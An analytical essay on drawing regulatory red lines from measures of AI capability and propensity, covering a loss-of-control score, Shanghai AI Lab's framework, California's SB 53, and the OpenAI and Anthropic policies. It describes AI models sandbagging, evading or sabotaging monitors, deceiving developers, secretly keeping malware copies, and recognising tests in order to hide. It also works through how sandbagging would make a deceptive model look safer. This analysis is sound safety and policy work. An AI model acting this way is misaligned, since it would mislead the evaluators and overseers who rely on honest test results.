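Two models have scores on both tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68.0% under pressure on *PropensityBench* and 0.78% on *SysAdmin*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% and 5.56%. Both sets of results are correct, but a regulator who set a limit of 10% would stop both models if it used *PropensityBench* and neither if it used *SysAdmin*.

Psychologists have a method for a similar problem in exams, where a mark of 70% means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. Item response theory estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale. A standard version gives the chance of a correct answer as:

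P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer changes near b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a = 1 and ability is two points above difficulty, it is 88%. The curve is S-shaped, and more ability never lowers the chance.

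More of a propensity can hurt. A coding agent with too little caution deletes the backups, and one with too much asks permission for every temporary file and never clears the disk. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each task a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two S-curves facing in opposite directions:

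P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the model's propensity. The first curve lowers the chance of success when propensity is too low, and the second lowers it when propensity is too high, so together they form a hill that peaks midway between the limits. The factor A makes the peak exactly 1, and an adjustment to a makes the hill steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the chance of success near 50% at each limit. If a task needs caution between −1 and 1, and a starts at 1, an agent at 0 succeeds every time. An agent at either limit succeeds about 57% of the time, and an agent one point beyond a limit succeeds 7% of the time.

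If an agent can't have too little of a propensity, as with sabotage, the lower limit disappears and the hill becomes a capability curve in reverse. A red line on deference to instructions, however, would need limits on both sides. An agent with too much deference wipes the backups for a malicious employee, and one with too little ignores a genuine order to stop, as some of the *SysAdmin* agents did.

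The method would appeal to a regulator mainly because it separates the limits, which are properties of the task, from θ, which is a property of the model. In principle, a harsh test and a mild one should then give the same θ for the same model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on 12 language models and four harmless propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They instructed each model to lean towards one extreme or the other, at graded strengths. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured value had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed level.

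The researchers also tested whether adding propensity to capability improves predictions. They trained a program to predict which of 360 questions a model would get right. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. The program's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. For models that were not pushed in either direction, the average score was 0.673 when the program used only the capabilities each question required, and 0.693 when it also used the propensities. In a test on six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019 on benchmarks the program had not been trained on and made no detectable difference on the others.

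These gains are small, and the outcome measured was correct answers, not harm. Propensities may matter more for agents that work for hours with real tools, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect. Any score that combines capability and propensity should have to outperform one based on capability alone.

The scale is still imprecise. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including the need for power. One language model wrote more than 8,000 test items, each with an intended interval on a seven-level scale, and a second model worked out the intervals without seeing the first model's answers. The two models' intervals had the same limits for 30.5% of items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. A one-level difference can matter a great deal, as in the caution example, where moving the upper limit from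 1 to 2 raises the chance of success for an agent at level 2 from 7% to 55%.

### The loss-of-control score

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, by Yao Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, combines the two kinds of measurement into one number. METR and the AI developer Anthropic had already organised risk reports around means, motive and opportunity. Huang's team measures three similar factors: misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E). They divide these into 13 aspects and test them with 29 tasks.

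Every task gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher meaning riskier. The average over an aspect's tasks is the aspect's score, and the average over a factor's aspects is the factor's score. The loss-of-control score is then the product:

LoC = M × C × E

The table below is a worked example for an imaginary model. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

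| Factor | Aspect scores (invented) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive, 10 tasks | Curiosity 0.20, self-preservation 0.40, power-seeking 0.30, bias towards AI 0.60, sycophancy 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Harm-enabling capability, 8 tasks | Autonomy 0.60, cyberattack 0.65, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Monitoring evasion, 11 tasks | Situational awareness 0.75, sandbagging 0.15, deception 0.60, persuasion 0.55, sabotage 0.20 | 0.45 |

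The score is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.117. For the 13 real models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17. Huang and colleagues describe this range as below the level that might enable loss of control. The scores look low partly because the product of several fractions is smaller than any one of them. A model with 0.55 on every factor, more than halfway up each scale, would score 0.17.

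Among the strongest models, the scores didn't follow general capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on the capability tasks, but GPT-5.2 had a lower failure rate in simulated emergencies, and the researchers attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. The models also scored much higher on noticing a monitor than on acting against it, averaging 0.71 on situational awareness but 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage.

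### What the factors contain

The product is supposed to be high only when motive, ability and weak control coincide, so each factor should measure what its name suggests. Monitoring evasion doesn't quite do this, because it averages measures of ability and inclination. Situational awareness is an ability, which the tasks test by asking, for example, which file in a folder contains the monitoring program. Sandbagging is an inclination, measured by how far a model's accuracy drops when it reads that a high score would prevent its release. Sabotage is in between, because the results section treats it as willingness, but the tasks give the model a strategy for defeating the monitor and record how often it succeeds, which is mostly a skill. As a result, a model can get a higher risk score just by being more observant.

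Sandbagging also distorts the capability factor. If the imaginary model's sandbagging score were 0.65 instead of 0.15, its evasion factor would rise from 0.45 to 0.55. If it also hid a third of its ability on the capability tasks, its capability factor would fall from 0.65 to 0.43. The product would drop from 0.117 to about 0.095, so a model that had become more deceptive would look safer.

A different weakness of the motive factor is that all ten of its tasks consist of questions or dialogue, and none gives the model tools to act with. In *PropensityBench*, models that knew the rule broke it anyway, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against relying on questionnaires for agents in general. One of the two curiosity tasks also rates a model as more misaligned the more often it asks for clarification of ambiguous requests, so a coding agent that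 checks before deleting anything would score worse on motive than one that guesses.

Most of the inputs are rates, so multiplying them avoids the worst problems of multiplying ranks. But the inputs are still scores from separate tests, and none is the probability of a step in a single chain of events. Their product can at best order models by risk, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

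### How well the score predicts failures

Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, 400 cases in total. Each scenario combines one aspect from each factor. In one scenario, an agent on an overloaded machine can kill another program to free up memory. In another, it has to destroy a sample of malicious software but can secretly keep a copy. A case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the harmful act and a separate language model acting as a monitor fails to detect it.

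Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84. Across pairs of model and scenario, using a score built from the three relevant aspects, it was 0.57. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 71% of the variation between models and 32% between pairs, so the score is considerably better at identifying the riskier models than at predicting which scenarios a particular model will fail in.

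With only thirteen models, a measured correlation of 0.84 would be compatible with a true value between roughly 0.54 and 0.95, even if the models were independent. Five of them come from the same family and probably share training methods, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. A stronger test would be to set the score's formula in advance and then use it to predict the failure rates of models released later.

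A more serious doubt is whether the failures reflect the agent's own tendencies, because several of the prompts push it towards the harmful act. In the malicious-software scenario, the system prompt, which sets the agent's role, tells it to archive the dangerous code in a hidden folder before deleting the sample. The agent's recorded reasoning then lists the secret copy among the things it needs to do. Another prompt casts the agent as "supreme arbitrator" over the future of intelligence and tells it that control of training data means control of superintelligence. An agent that goes along with this may be power-hungry or may just be following instructions. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of similar behaviour, warns that role-play tests can confuse a model's own tendencies with obedience to a fictional character. It instead compares versions of each task that differ in one respect,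 such as whether the official route is blocked or whether the agent has permission to take a shortcut.

A model that obeys harmful instructions poses a real risk, but that risk is misuse. We can't tell from the validation whether the score predicts harm that a model would initiate by itself, which is what loss of control usually refers to.

Huang's team also report no comparison between their multiplied score and one that uses capability alone or one that adds the three factors. Without the capability-only comparison, we can't tell how much the motive and evasion tests contribute to the 0.84. This matters because the factors tend to move together. Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher on motive with step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off, and generally higher on capability too. The contrast between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro is some evidence that capability isn't the only factor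 that matters, but it involves only two models.

The missing comparison with addition is just as important. When all the factors have middling values, adding and multiplying give nearly the same ranking. For example, a model scoring 0.40, 0.65 and 0.45 ranks above one scoring 0.30, 0.70 and 0.40 either way. The rankings differ when one factor is close to zero. A third model scoring 0.05, 0.90 and 0.80 has the highest sum, at 1.75, but by far the lowest product, at 0.036. Testing whether a near-zero factor makes the others harmless requires models like the third.

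The best evidence that motive matters comes from an intervention in which Huang's team trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on examples of good conduct in the three motive aspects where it had done worst. Its failure rate on the 400 cases fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general benchmarks barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. Since ability stayed roughly constant, inclination must account for much of the drop, though the inclination that changed may have been one to obey bad instructions. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the failure rate further, to 22%.

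Huang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say that multiplying the three factors reflects the need for all of them but leaves their interactions unexplored. They also say that they validated the score in simulations because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, and that the field needs more realistic simulations. Developers have the same difficulty. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, says that realistic tests of propensity remain hard to build and includes only one, on honesty.

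### What a regulator would need to draw a line

The score is already useful for deciding which models to examine first and which weakness to fix. Using it as a red line would require at least three more things.

One is a cut-off, which Huang's team don't propose. The existing range of scores can't supply it, because nobody knows whether 0.17 is far below the danger point or just short of it. A regulator might choose a tolerable failure rate in the 400 cases and use the corresponding score, but that rate wouldn't show how often real incidents would happen, because the cases are artificial emergencies in which even an ordinary model failed about a third of the time. The cut-off would also apply only to one fixed version of the tests. The framework allows researchers to replace tasks as models improve, which could push an unchanged model over the line.

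The line would also need an error margin. If each factor in the worked example could be off by 0.05, the score of 0.117 could be as low as 0.084 or as high as 0.158 when the errors all point the same way. If the errors are independent, the likely range is about 0.095 to 0.139, which is still two-fifths as wide as the spread between the safest and riskiest of the 13 models. A rule would have to specify whether a model crosses the line when its best estimate does or when the top of its range does. The second option makes the developer bear the consequences of poor measurement, and the developer is in the best position to pay for more tests.

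The hardest problem is that a low score on one factor can offset very high scores on the others. A model with 0.95 on capability, 0.95 on evasion and 0.05 on motive would have a combined score of 0.045, lower than any of the 13 models. Because it would be extremely capable and very good at escaping notice, it would be safe only if the motive score was right. Motive has the weakest tests, and developers could lower the motive score by training the model on questions like those in the test. A regulator could set a separate limit on each factor, so that a very high capability score has consequences whatever the combined score is.

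Averages within a factor hide extremes in the same way. If the imaginary model sabotaged its monitor successfully every time, its sabotage score would rise from 0.20 to 1.00, but its overall score would rise only from 0.117 to 0.159, which is still within the range of the 13 models. With its original scores, taking the worst aspect of each factor instead of the average would give the model 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75, or 0.315, nearly three times its official score. Because the same test results can give such different scores, a red line would have to specify the rule for combining them.

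## Lines that are crossed only when both conditions hold

A both-conditions line has a separate cut-off for each measurement, so nobody has to decide how to combine them into one number. For the coding agent, the company might set the capability cut-off at defeating the backup protections in half of the trials where it is told to, and the propensity cut-off at one unprompted attempt per 1,000 ordinary tasks.

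Separate cut-offs for capability and propensity can rank two agents in the wrong order. An agent that defeats the protections 95% of the time and makes 0.9 attempts per 1,000 tasks stays below this line, while one that defeats them 51% of the time and makes 1.1 attempts crosses it. If nothing else stopped them, the first agent, which stays in service, would delete backups about 0.86 times per 1,000 tasks, and the second, which is withdrawn, would do so only about 0.56 times.

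The rule must also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 test tasks without attempting a deletion. An agent with a true rate of two attempts per 1,000 would have about a 14% chance of the same result, so the test doesn't establish that this agent is below the cut-off. The agent stays in service if the regulator has to prove that it is over the cut-off, but comes off the servers if the developer has to prove that it is under. In the second case, the line works as a capability threshold until the developer has run more tests.

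Three prominent texts bring ability and disposition together, in different words and with different answers about who has to prove what.

### Propensity as part of an overall judgment

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, publish a joint framework that divides every threat into three parts. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including any oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever sets off the harm. The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.

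The model's own disposition counts toward a red line only as a threat source. According to the website for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the threat source for loss of control is the model's "control-undermining propensity". For misuse, it is malicious outsiders, so a misuse red line can apply to a model with no harmful inclination.

The framework's red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings. Models that cross neither line are in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone must have their development, deployment or both suspended.

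Analysts use the three parts of this red line to work out which combinations could lead to the unacceptable outcome, and the line doesn't strictly require a separate finding on each part. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adopts the same red and yellow lines for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It recommends a holistic judgment "rather than having a test for each dimension" and adds a fourth consideration, society's resilience. A model crosses a threshold when environment, source and capability together exceed what society can absorb. Under this rule, great capability could presumably make up for weak evidence of a harmful disposition, which isn't possible when a line strictly requires both conditions.

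Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) placed most models in the green zone and some reasoning models in the yellow zone for both strategic deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line in any area.

The deception rating came partly from a test of honesty under pressure. Testers asked a neutral question to find out what a model believed, asked again while pressuring it to lie, and recorded how often the two answers matched. Comparing the two answers separates lying from ignorance. The yellow line was a score of 40%, so a model would trigger the warning only if it contradicted its own belief in more than 60% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest score, 45%, so it passed despite contradicting itself in 55% of cases.

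The other deception test covered sandbagging, again with a yellow line at 0.4. The printed formula for its safety score never gives a result below 0.85, so no model could fall below the line. The testers describe some models as close to it, so they presumably used a different formula. A cut-off is of little use to a regulator unless outsiders can recompute which models cross it.

The finding that no model crossed a red line is also weak evidence of safety for deception. That red line concerns models that intentionally pursue actions causing real-world harm. The testers say that current evaluations are not comprehensive or realistic enough to assess this, and that deciding it requires expert judgment as well as scores. In effect, they counted an inconclusive result as "not crossed". They were more cautious about biological and chemical risks, reporting that they couldn't rule out the yellow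 zone for most models.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026 with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A new deception experiment found that making 1–5% of the training data misleading was enough to cause dishonesty in other domains. A new self-replication scenario subjects the agent to repeated threats of termination. But the update's abstract and overview table don't assign zones, so they don't show whether the newer models moved towards the red line. In August 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported that the indices on a separate risk monitor run by Concordia AI had risen severalfold, as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

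### Deceptive conduct as a legal trigger

California's Senate Bill 53 comes closer to a true AND. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists four kinds of incident. Three involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The remaining kind is about deception, and it has several conditions that must all hold:

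- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three conditions describe conduct, which is direct evidence of propensity. The definition requires capability only implicitly, through the risk clause. A weak model that clumsily edits a log has deceived its developer but barely raises the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't meet the definition. A highly capable model that never deceives anyone doesn't meet it either, however dangerous it would be if misused.

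The risk clause depends on how California's SB 53 (2025) defines catastrophic risk. Under that definition, evading the control of a developer or user is one route to catastrophic risk, so successful evasion could help satisfy both parts of the test. But the definition concerns very large-scale harm, so a coding agent that hid one deleted file from its developer would probably not qualify.

The exemption for evaluations makes this line work quite differently from the laboratory tests in the last section. If testers leave the coding agent alone with a tempting opportunity to falsify its logs, and it does, the developer has nothing to report under this provision. The same conduct may count if it happens during a routine speed test or while the agent is working for a customer. The exemption has a sensible rationale, since a developer might test less if it had to report every time its testers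 elicited such conduct. But it also means that the best-controlled evidence about propensity can't trigger the line.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an analysis of the bill, says that late amendments limited two of the other kinds of incident to cases involving "death or bodily injury", but it quotes the deception provision without any such limit. Deception is thus the one kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is hurt, so these reports serve as an early warning.

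It isn't a red line in the full sense, though, because crossing it leads to a report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports could still help regulators draw red lines. Participants in a policy meeting described in The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* (2025) saw incidents both as real-time signs that a model is approaching a red line and as evidence for setting new ones.

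The word "demonstrates" puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an incident occurred. In practice, usually only the developer will have the logs, and it has to decide whether its own model has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A developer that is unsure can read the clause narrowly and report nothing.

### Disposition written as ability

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to comply with laws including SB 53, has three tiers for loss of control. The tiers combine how well a model works on its own with how well it can deceive. A Tier 2 model performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. One example is a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring systems "if incentivized to do so".

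Both halves of OpenAI's Tier 2 are capabilities, although the tier sounds like it combines capability and propensity. A model that could evade its monitors, but would do so only if someone gave it a reason, still reaches Tier 2. For the tier to require both capability and propensity, OpenAI would have to replace "can exploit gaps if incentivized" with something like "exploits gaps without anyone asking it to".

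The phrase is hard to test as written. If testers offer the coding agent a reward for deleting the backups unnoticed and it declines, it may still have the skill. To find out, they would have to instruct it directly or retrain it until it tries. The July tests in Shanghai have the reverse problem. In the sandbagging test, for instance, Shanghai AI Lab told models to answer exactly 25% of questions correctly, measured how close they came, and counted success as a sign of scheming. OpenAI lists almost the same behaviour, underperforming subtly "when instructed", as an example of Tier 1 ability. OpenAI's classification seems better, because a model that aims for 25% on request is following instructions.

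OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Good behaviour doesn't keep a model out of a tier, but propensity can still influence the final decision, because the company considers the probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards when it judges the remaining risk. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on AI self-improvement.

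### What requiring both does to errors

The protection from a line that requires both conditions depends on how often each test is wrong. Suppose a capability test catches 90% of the models that are able to cause a harm, and a propensity test catches 50% of those inclined to cause it. If the errors are independent, a line that requires both findings catches 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of the models that are both able and inclined. A line that either finding can trigger catches 95% of them, because it misses only the 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, that both tests miss.

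The table gives the share of each kind of model that would be stopped under three rules.

| True state of the model | Capability test alone | Both findings (AND) | Either finding (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and inclined | 90% | 45% | 95% |
| Able, not inclined | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| Inclined, not able | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Neither | 10% | 1% | 19% |

A rule that requires both capability and propensity can't catch more dangerous models than the weaker of its two tests. For example, if the capability test catches 90% of dangerous models, the propensity test catches 50%, and their errors are independent, the rule catches 45%. Improving the capability test to 100% would raise that only to 50%, while improving the propensity test to 80% would raise it to 72%.

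But the AND rule also raises fewer false alarms, and how much that matters depends on how common dangerous models are. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous because they are both able and inclined to cause harm, 190 are only able, 40 are only inclined, and 760 are neither. The capability test alone would stop 260 models, 9 of them dangerous. The AND rule would stop about 31, including 4 or 5 dangerous ones. The OR rule would stop about 349, including 9 or 10 dangerous ones.

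Using the AND rule instead of the capability test alone therefore avoids about 224 needless stops and lets through an extra 4.5 dangerous models on average, or roughly 50 needless stops avoided for each additional miss. In this example, the AND rule is better only if missing a dangerous model is less than 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. That could easily be true if the harm is deleted backups, but it almost certainly isn't if the harm kills thousands of people, unless stopping a model is also extraordinarily bad.

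The rule for inconclusive results can change these figures as much as a better test would. Suppose the propensity test catches 50% of models inclined to cause harm and is inconclusive for another 30%. Counting inconclusive results as positive raises the share of dangerous models caught from 45% to 72%. If the test is also inconclusive for 40% of models with no harmful inclination, the share of capable but harmless models stopped rises from 9% to 45%. The combined line then loses much of its advantage over a capability test, but developers gain a strong reason to produce clearer evidence.

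### One skill that defeats both tests

All of this assumes that the tests fail independently. They wouldn't if a model could tell when it was being tested, hide its ability in the capability test, and behave well in the propensity test.

Experiments have already found each condition separately. In the Shanghai sandbagging test, DeepSeek-V3 normally answered 80% of the questions correctly. When told to aim for various lower scores, it came within about 11 percentage points of the target on average. This shows the capability to underperform, but not the propensity. In another experiment in the same report, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers in 13% of multi-turn attempts to extract them when told in the prompt that it was being monitored, and in 35% when told that it wasn't. Most of the other models showed little or no gap.

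Suppose 40% of dangerous models can recognise tests, and this cuts each test's chance of detecting them to a fifth of normal, or 18% for capability and 10% for propensity. Among these models, the AND rule catches 1.8% and the OR rule 26%. Across all dangerous models, the AND rule's catch rate falls from 45% to about 28%, and the OR rule's from 95% to about 67%.

Both rules work less well when models recognise the tests and hide. The OR rule loses more percentage points because it relies on one test catching what the other misses, but the AND rule has almost no chance of stopping the models that hide best. Repeating the same tests wouldn't help much, since a model that recognised them once would probably do so again. A regulator would benefit more from a method that fails for different reasons, such as examining the model's internal activity or checking logs of its real work.

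The test error rates may also be too optimistic. Testers can't know how many dangerous models they missed in real use, so they may have to estimate the catch rate on models they deliberately trained to misbehave. If those models are easier to detect than ones that became harmful by accident, a test that catches 50% of the first kind could catch far fewer of the second.

### Why a regulator might still require both

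In the invented figures above, only about 3% of the models stopped by the capability test alone are dangerous, compared with 14% under the AND rule. This is a reasonable case for requiring both conditions when harm is limited, because investigators have limited time and a line that mostly stops harmless models may lose the support it needs to stay in force.

Rules on conduct alone have the same problem. Stix and colleagues quote a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that defines loss of control to include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this covers a coding agent that ignores a file-naming instruction. Stix and colleagues warn that, without a clear definition, people may "cry wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, which could make the threat seem remote and speculative. A capability condition would screen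 out most of these trivial events.

A line that requires both conditions might also be easier for rival states to accept. Under a limit on capability, a country has to give up something useful, such as a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It would give up much less under a line that stops only models that are also inclined to act against their operators, because no government wants a model that disobeys it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from an international series of meetings between scientists, proposes red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, and compares the task with avoiding nuclear war. The Shanghai framework and the California law already address models that undermine their developers' control, though the framework uses risk zones and the law a duty to report.

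Even if states agreed on the principle, they would still have to agree on how to check compliance. An inspector from another country could run a capability test and get much the same result as the developer, but the result of a propensity test depends heavily on the circumstances, as DeepSeek-R1's two figures illustrate. A government that disliked the result could blame the prompt. States may find it easier to accept the line than to accept a finding that one of their own models has crossed it.

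### Missed models, late triggers and disputed dispositions

The July results show how lenient a line can be when it requires both conditions. Suppose a regulator had drawn a line for models that are both persuasive and dishonest, using the Shanghai yellow lines as cut-offs. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but every model passed the honesty test, so none would have crossed the combined line, not even those that contradicted their own beliefs about half the time. A stricter honesty cut-off would have changed this, so the result reflects the testers' choice of cut-off more than the models' safety.

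The line may also trigger too late. Testers can watch a capability grow from one model to the next, but they can't observe whether a model will misuse a capability until it has it. By then the developer has trained the model and may be using it internally. Under SB 53, the deception must already have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the reporting period begins only when the developer discovers it, which takes longer if the model deceives well.

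Discovering late that a model crosses a red line is much more serious if the model has been openly released. Tse and colleagues call for suspending the release of a model that crosses a red line. If the model is already out, they say, nobody can reverse the release, and the wider ecosystem of hosts and users has to respond. A finding about the model's propensities also loses much of its value, because users can change them. A small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and ordinary training data can weaken it by accident. A skilled team can then pass the altered model on to people who couldn't have made it themselves.

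Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a proprietary one. They don't extend this to loss of control, where they find no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk. Even so, it would be unwise to base the decision to release a very capable model's weights solely on a clean propensity test, because the test applies only to the version the developer trained.

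A developer that keeps control of its model can more safely use a both-conditions line, provided that the line isn't the only protection. It could apply strong safeguards once the model reaches a certain capability, whatever the propensity tests find, and reserve the both-conditions line for a more drastic step such as shutting the model down. If the tests missed a dangerous propensity, the safeguards would still be in place. If the safeguards also depended on both conditions, the same miss would leave them off a model able to cause the harm.

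People could still disagree about what counts as a propensity. Suppose the coding agent deletes the backups during an ordinary job, after a manager has told it to free up space "by any means". The regulator could call this a harmful propensity, because the agent took an irreversible step without asking. The developer could call it obedience to a careless instruction, and an engineer might find that the agent had mistaken the backups for temporary files. These distinctions wouldn't matter under a line based on capability alone, but they could determine whether the agent has to be shut down under a line that requires both conditions. The rule therefore needs to specify in advance which instructions excuse an action, whether carelessness counts, and how many incidents establish a propensity.

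## Capability levels that oblige a developer to assess propensity

The duty to assess propensity applies before anyone has shown that a model is inclined to cause harm. Once testers find that a coding agent can get past a company's backup protections, the company must investigate whether the agent would do so unprompted, and report the evidence. Someone then decides whether the agent may keep running on the company's servers, and with what restrictions.

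A red line that requires both capability and propensity would not apply to a well-behaved agent, while an assessment duty would still require the company to investigate it. But the two designs can lead to the same result. If the company restricts an agent only when the investigation finds a harmful propensity, a dangerous model would still have to fail both the capability test and the propensity test to be caught. With the error rates used earlier, the company would catch the same 45% of dangerous models. An assessment duty protects better only if missing evidence counts against the model, or if the investigation is more thorough than a routine propensity test.

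The propensity assessment can be more thorough because fewer models need it. In the invented population of 1,000 models, the capability test flagged 260. With a million test tasks, a regulator could give every model 1,000 tasks, or give each of the 260 about 3,850. For an agent that attempts a deletion in two tasks out of 1,000, the longer test would cut the chance of seeing no attempts from 14% to 0.05%, as long as the agent behaves in tests as it would in ordinary work.

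### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined one of these levels, AI R&D-4, as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. If a model reached this level, the company had to protect its weights against theft by non-state attackers and write an "affirmative case". The case had to identify the most pressing risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The evidence would cover the model's capabilities,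 its alignment and the safeguards around it.

A model's research skill is a reason to investigate its goals. A model that does a researcher's job needs much of a researcher's access, and could use it to tamper with experiments or with the training of later models. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main worry at this capability level was that AI systems might sabotage the company from within.

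Anthropic could rule out AI R&D-4 by showing that a model fell short of an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. If Anthropic couldn't show through testing that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

As models improved, it became hard to rule out that they had reached the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but conceded that its confidence depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore published a report on Opus 4.6, even though the policy didn't require an affirmative case for a model that Anthropic had found to be below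 the threshold.

The promise replaced a question about an absolute level with a comparison between two models, which is easier to answer because both can take the same tests. It also made a mistake about the threshold less serious. Under the old rule, wrongly concluding that a model had not crossed the threshold could have meant that misalignment was never examined, whereas an unnecessary report wastes some staff time.

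### Reliance, access and moderate autonomy

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has a threshold called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals autonomously. The combination must make it plausible that the systems could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic expected the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

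Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so a model can cross this threshold without becoming more capable. If the software company replaces its coding agent's read-only rights with an administrator's password and stops checking its work, the same agent could move from below the threshold to above it. A threshold that includes reliance and access fits the chain of probabilities better than a test of skill alone, because opportunity is one of the factors in that chain. A regulator would need to know what access the company had granted, as well as the test results, to determine whether the duty applies.

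By version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the threshold had become "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Despite the new name, a model with no harmful inclination could meet it, because the definition still depends only on what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently".

At this threshold, Anthropic undertakes to report on its systems' "capabilities and propensities, our monitoring practices, and the overall level of risk". It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine some of the following:

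- Compartments, restrictions and code review that leave models few chances for sabotage.
- Tests showing that models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally have to go unnoticed.
- Monitoring or restricting what models do inside the company.
- Evidence that models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users".

A developer could make this argument without evidence about propensity if its restrictions and monitoring were strong enough. It would still have to describe the model's propensities in its report, but the decision to keep using the model needn't depend on them.

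### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has a higher threshold for AI that automates research. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice both the earlier rate and the rate it would otherwise expect, and the automation of research could plausibly explain much of the increase. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

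Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold scale-up in total. A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up.

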